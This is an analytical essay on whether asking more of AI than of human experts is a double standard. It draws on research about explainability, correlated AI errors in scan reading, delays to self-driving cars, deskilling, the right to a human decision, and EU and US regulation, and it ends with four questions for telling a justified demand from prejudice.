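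Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that patients receive the joint decision of an AI and a doctor, which can be worse than the AI's own. He cites an experiment by Schemmer and others in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% with the help of an AI that was right 86% of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when the AI disagreed. People can also rely on an AI too much. When Dell'Acqua had 181 recruiters assess job candidates, those with an AI that was 85% accurate did worse than those with one that was 75% accurate, because they put in less effort.

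Most of the experiments that Buijsman reviews found little or no benefit from showing people which features an AI had relied on, though a few found that explanations helped when they made the AI's answer easier to check. His evidence could also support removing the human, since everyone in the hotel experiment would have done better by accepting the AI's answer. He concedes that outcomes give no reason to reject an opaque system that leads to better results overall. His remaining argument is that people have an interest in understanding and contesting decisions about their lives. He would therefore avoid systems that make the decision and leave a human to check it, and instead use AI to support people who can explain the decision themselves.

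Others doubt that anyone, human or machine, owes a full explanation in most cases. Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) argue that requiring explanations others can verify lowers the quality of open-ended decisions, in which people have to discover the criteria as they go. They think this is true whether a person or an AI decides, but that fairness, legality or trust can still justify the requirement. Karlan and Kugelberg object in *No right to an explanation* (2025) that defenders of such a right single out automated decisions without good reason. On both views, asking for less explanation from AI would mean asking for less from people too.

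### The cost of waiting

A strict standard also harms people if it keeps a better-than-human system out of use. In RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled 500 scenarios for introducing self-driving cars. They compared allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than American drivers with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Introducing them earlier saved more lives in nearly all conditions, possibly hundreds of thousands over 30 years, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

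That estimate depends on how early use affects the cars' later spread and improvement. About 35,200 people died on US roads in 2015. If cars that were 10% safer did half of all driving, they would save about 1,760 lives a year, or 53,000 over 30 years. The estimate is larger than that, so most of it must come from the cars spreading and improving sooner because of early use. The benefit would shrink if companies learned little from their early cars, or if the public banned them after a shocking crash. California's suspension of Cruise in 2023 shows that the second risk is real.

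The same reasoning applies to expert work. If radiologists misread 5% of 10,000 scans a year and an AI misreads 4%, each year of waiting results in 100 extra mistakes. Waiting for a version that misreads 2% does not make up for those mistakes, because the hospital could have used the 4% version first and upgraded later. Waiting can be better only if the 4% figure is doubtful, or if early adoption does damage that is hard to undo or that an average error rate does not capture.

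### One system reading 10,000 scans

An average does not show how mistakes are spread over time. Suppose the radiologists' mistakes are independent, so that misreading one scan does not change the chance of misreading the next. If they read *N* = 10,000 scans a year with an error rate of *p* = 0.05, they make *Np* = 500 mistakes in an average year. Each scan adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance, a measure of how much the total varies from year to year. The variance is therefore 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 475, and the standard deviation is its square root, about 22 mistakes.

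Now suppose that one AI reads every scan. Its mistakes are correlated errors, which tend to occur together, for instance because hospitals buy a new scanner whose images differ from those it learned from. Let *r* be the correlation between mistakes on any two scans. Each ordered pair of scans now adds *r* × *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance, and there are *N*(*N* − 1) such pairs, so

variance = *Np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]

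Even a small correlation has a large effect across 10,000 scans. With a correlation of 0.01, learning that the AI misread one scan raises the chance that it misread another from 4% to only about 5%. But the part in square brackets is about 101, so the variance is 384 × 101, or about 38,800, and the standard deviation is about 197.

| | Independent radiologists | One AI |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5% | 4% |
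| Mistakes in an average year | 500 | 400 |
| Standard deviation | 22 | 197 |
| Mistakes in the worst year out of 100 | about 550 | about 860 |

The last row assumes that yearly totals follow a bell curve. Real totals would probably have a longer tail of bad years, which would make the AI's worst years even worse. Although the AI is better on average, in about one year in five it would make more mistakes than the radiologists do in their worst year out of a hundred. Scale causes the problem. At a clinic with 100 scans a year, the standard deviations would be 2.2 and 2.8, and nobody would notice the difference.

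If every mistake does the same harm, good years offset bad ones and the AI is the better choice. Bad years matter more if, say, a surge of missed tumours overwhelms the clinics that treat them. A health service that cared only about its worst year in a hundred could, without inconsistency, require the AI to misread no more than about 2.1% of scans, less than half the radiologists' rate. Or it could accept the AI's 4% error rate and reduce *r* to 0.001, which has the same effect. It might do that by introducing the AI at a few hospitals at a time, rechecking it whenever equipment changes, or using two different systems.

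A second system helps only if it fails on different cases from the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 AI models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Accurate models had the most similar errors, even when different companies had made them. The study did not include people, who may also choose the same tempting wrong answers, and its agreement rate is not the *r* in the formula. Still, a hospital that buys systems from two companies may get less protection than it expects.

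Shared judgments can also concentrate harm on the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of job applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, almost everyone would have got an interview somewhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. Some of them may have been unqualified, but a good applicant whom the models undervalue could be rejected by every firm.

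Human mistakes are correlated too. If 50 radiologists read 200 scans each, and each radiologist's mistakes have a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation rises only from 22 to 38. Mistakes that a whole profession shares are more dangerous. If the correlation across all 10,000 scans reached 0.008, the radiologists' results would vary as much as the AI's. Such shared mistakes do happen. For decades, many doctors advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, which raises the risk of sudden infant death. The advice probably contributed to tens of thousands of deaths before it changed around 1990. Machines have one advantage, because an engineer who finds a shared fault can correct it everywhere at once.

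### Mistakes that nobody expects

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts that human reasoning is as opaque as an AI's but thinks the opacity is less risky in humans, because human minds evolved slowly and work in similar ways, so we know roughly how they go wrong. AI systems change quickly and differ in their data and goals, so one might discriminate in ways no person would think of, and hide it better. Hill concludes that asking for more transparency from AI is not a double standard, since we would ask the same of a new and unpredictable kind of human.

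Unfamiliar mistakes can also do more harm because other people are less likely to catch them. Buijsman mentions that Tesla's driving software once took a full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed the car on a motorway, a mistake that few people would think to test for. *From Process to Evidence* notes that the risk from a tool depends on how often it fails, how badly, and how likely someone is to notice in time. For mistakes of equal severity, the share of cases that end in harm is

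*p* × (1 − *q*)

where *q* is the chance that somebody catches the mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that radiologists misread 5% of scans and colleagues catch 60% of these mistakes, so 2% of patients come to harm. If an AI misreads 4% but colleagues catch only 30%, 2.8% come to harm. To match the radiologists, the AI would have to misread fewer than 2.9%. A patient who demands a lower error rate from the AI for this reason is holding both to the same standard, which is how many patients come to harm.

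The argument weakens as people gain experience with a particular system. The mistakes of a program that has read a million scans without changing are better known than those of a newly qualified radiologist, but this isn't true of a model that its maker replaces every few months. Unfamiliar mistakes can even be useful, because a radiologist and an AI that fail on different scans will catch more of each other's mistakes than two radiologists with the same training.

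### Responsibility and the right to a human decision

Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, lost her chance of federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one official looked into it. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) takes this story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil and asks whether people should have a right to a human decision in such cases.

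Huq examines four possible grounds for a right to a human decision and finds that none supports it in general. Accuracy does not support it, because machines often make fewer mistakes on tasks that both they and humans can do. Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which in 2018 gave in to pressure from residents and dropped an effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes, then found far fewer by relying on human choices. Even if a machine's mistakes fall more heavily on one race, going back to human officials may only produce more mistakes with the same pattern. Dignity does not support the right either, because an applicant may find it more humiliating to have a hurried or hostile official look through their failings. Huq instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

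The African Union, Canada, China, the EU and the US are among those that have endorsed some right to a human decision, according to *The right to human decision*. This right can be an appeal from an AI to a person, a choice to opt out of AI altogether, or a ban on machines making certain decisions. An appeal is the easiest to defend, because it might have helped Taylor and because people can appeal against many human decisions too. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) models its version on due process, the procedural protection that US law already gives people against officials.

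An appeal is worth little if the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the original decision-maker. Appealing an AI's decision to another copy of the same AI would be nearly pointless, as would appealing to an official who always defers to it. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that Europe's version of the right has failed to serve any of its possible purposes, from accuracy to dignity. He proposes involving people before and after an automated decision and in overseeing the system, instead of relying on one person to approve each result.

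*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that judges face appeals and can answer for misconduct, and that nobody has worked out how to replicate this for AI agents that act independently. But human experts answer for fewer of their mistakes than people may suppose. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined records from New York hospitals in 1984, found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence had filed a malpractice claim. A company can also accept liability for a machine. The maker of IDx-DR, an AI that detects eye disease caused by diabetes, did so by taking out malpractice insurance. Requiring somebody to pay and put things right when an AI fails is the ordinary standard, but requiring that an individual human be at fault needs a further reason, such as the belief that fear of disgrace makes people careful.

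People can disagree about whether a judge who bends a rule for a sympathetic party has made a mistake. Posner and Saran found that GPT followed the law more strictly than professional judges, as law students did, and that none of their prompts made it decide like the judges. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) argues that flaws in human judgment do not show that a machine would do better, because decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations. But a litigant who fails to arouse sympathy may prefer a machine that follows the law strictly.

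### When experts lose the skill

Experts who rely on AI may get worse at doing the work without it. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that perform colonoscopies, in which doctors look for growths that could become cancer. Before the centres introduced an AI that points out growths, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, the rate in examinations without the AI was 22.4%. The study compared two periods, so other changes, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the drop.

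Patients could still benefit overall. Suppose that doctors with the AI find growths in 33% of patients, an invented figure. Compared with the original 28.4%, patients gain 4.6 points when the AI is in use and lose 6 when it is not, so the gains outweigh the losses if doctors use it in more than about 57% of examinations. The danger is a breakdown that affects every hospital at once. Each hospital gains by adopting the AI. A reserve of skilled doctors would limit the damage from a breakdown, but it protects everyone, so no single hospital has much reason to pay for it.

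Few people regret that engineers have stopped using slide rules, but a skill is worth protecting if people need it when the machine fails, to judge the machine's work, or to train those who will improve on it. To maintain flying skills without giving up automation, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines in 2013 to have pilots fly by hand more often. The equivalent in medicine would be for doctors to work regularly without AI, which would address the loss of skill directly. Requiring the AI to be more accurate would not address that loss, and might worsen it by giving doctors more reason to rely on the AI.

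### What the law requires of people and machines

Legislators control human experts mainly by deciding who may practise, and machines mainly by deciding what each product may do.

| | Human expert | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to work | Degree, examinations, supervised practice and a licence | For medical devices, authorisation for a stated use; in the EU, extra duties for "high-risk" systems |
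| Scope | Broad: a US medical licence is not limited to one specialty | Narrow: the stated use only |
| Evidence of accuracy | Examination results; usually no measured error rate in practice | Test results, from a clinical trial in some cases |
| Explanation | Depends on the profession and the decision | In the EU, a right to an explanation of certain decisions |
| After a mistake | Malpractice claims, disciplinary boards | Claims against the maker or user, recalls |

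Neither AI nor human doctors face the stricter standard in every respect. Before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR in 2018, its maker had to test it on 900 patients, and it detected 87% of those with more than mild eye disease. Newly qualified eye doctors don't go through such a trial. But the FDA has cleared most medical AI by an easier route, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, often without a new clinical trial. Few AI systems that generate text have been approved as medical devices. An interviewee in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) knew of only one in the EU, which answers questions under a clinician's direct oversight.

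European law also sets different rules for explaining AI and human decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the EU's data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with serious effects, with exceptions. Where such a decision is allowed, they can contest the result and have a person intervene. The AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a high-risk system played in a decision. Someone a bank clerk turns down on a hunch may have no comparable right. The gap could also encourage companies to have a person merely sign off on a decision so that it no longer counts as fully automated. The EU's highest court limited that tactic in 2023 by ruling that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

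Much of the law relies on human review without evidence that it works. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) suggests that testing whether overseers catch mistakes could be the best safeguard, but expects regulators to find it too costly. In 2026, New York's courts adopted a policy with a model rule that anyone who uses AI for a filing must review it carefully and certify the review by signing. *From Process to Evidence* objects that the official guidance calls for error rates that nobody has measured. Careful review can catch an invented citation, but a lawyer would have to redo the research to find a relevant precedent that the AI left out.

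The strictest rule is a ban. In August 2025 Illinois prohibited AI therapy, with fines of up to $10,000, though licensed therapists may still use AI for paperwork and similar support. The state also bars unlicensed people from practising as therapists, however gifted they are, but they can train, pass an examination and get a licence. An AI has no equivalent route, whatever its results. In a 2025 trial with 210 adults, a chatbot called Therabot reduced symptoms of depression more than being on a waiting list did. The trial does not show that chatbots are as good as therapists, or safe for someone in crisis. A temporary ban while researchers find out would be easy to defend, but Illinois set no result that would end its ban.

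### How to tell a justified demand from a prejudice

*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026), an essay on whether to believe what AI systems report about their inner states, suggests a warning sign. People who discount a statement because of the category its source belongs to, and not because of anything about the statement, are likely to miss the truth. The same applies to demands on an AI's work. Anyone who asks more of an AI than of a human expert could answer four questions:

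1. What harm does the demand prevent, and is an AI more likely than a human to cause it?
2. Would you make the same demand of a human who posed the same risk?
3. Does the demand prevent more harm than it causes, including the harm from delay?
4. What evidence would lead you to drop it?

Requiring a health service to introduce a scan-reading AI at a few hospitals first guards against mistakes that happen everywhere at once. A careful health service would ask the same of a single contractor who offered to read all 10,000 scans by one new method. The requirement causes a short delay, and the service can drop it once the AI's mistakes prove to be nearly independent of one another. By contrast, a patient who demands to see the network's internal weights before accepting a diagnosis would learn nothing useful from them, and would never ask a radiologist for a brain scan. An engineer investigating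 a series of missed tumours, however, has good reason to ask for the weights.

Requiring an AI to misread fewer than 2.1% of scans when radiologists misread 5% may or may not be a double standard. The requirement is consistent if the person making it worries about years with unusually many errors and would relax the limit if the AI's mistakes became less correlated.

If someone opposes AI judges because they make too many mistakes, refusing all evidence about their accuracy is a sign of prejudice. The same refusal isn't a sign of prejudice in someone who thinks only a human has the right to punish, because that objection doesn't depend on accuracy. A better test of that objection is whether the person would also object to a human who works the same way. For example, people who want another person to consider their case should also object to a human judge who signs a clerk's sentencing decisions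 without reading them.
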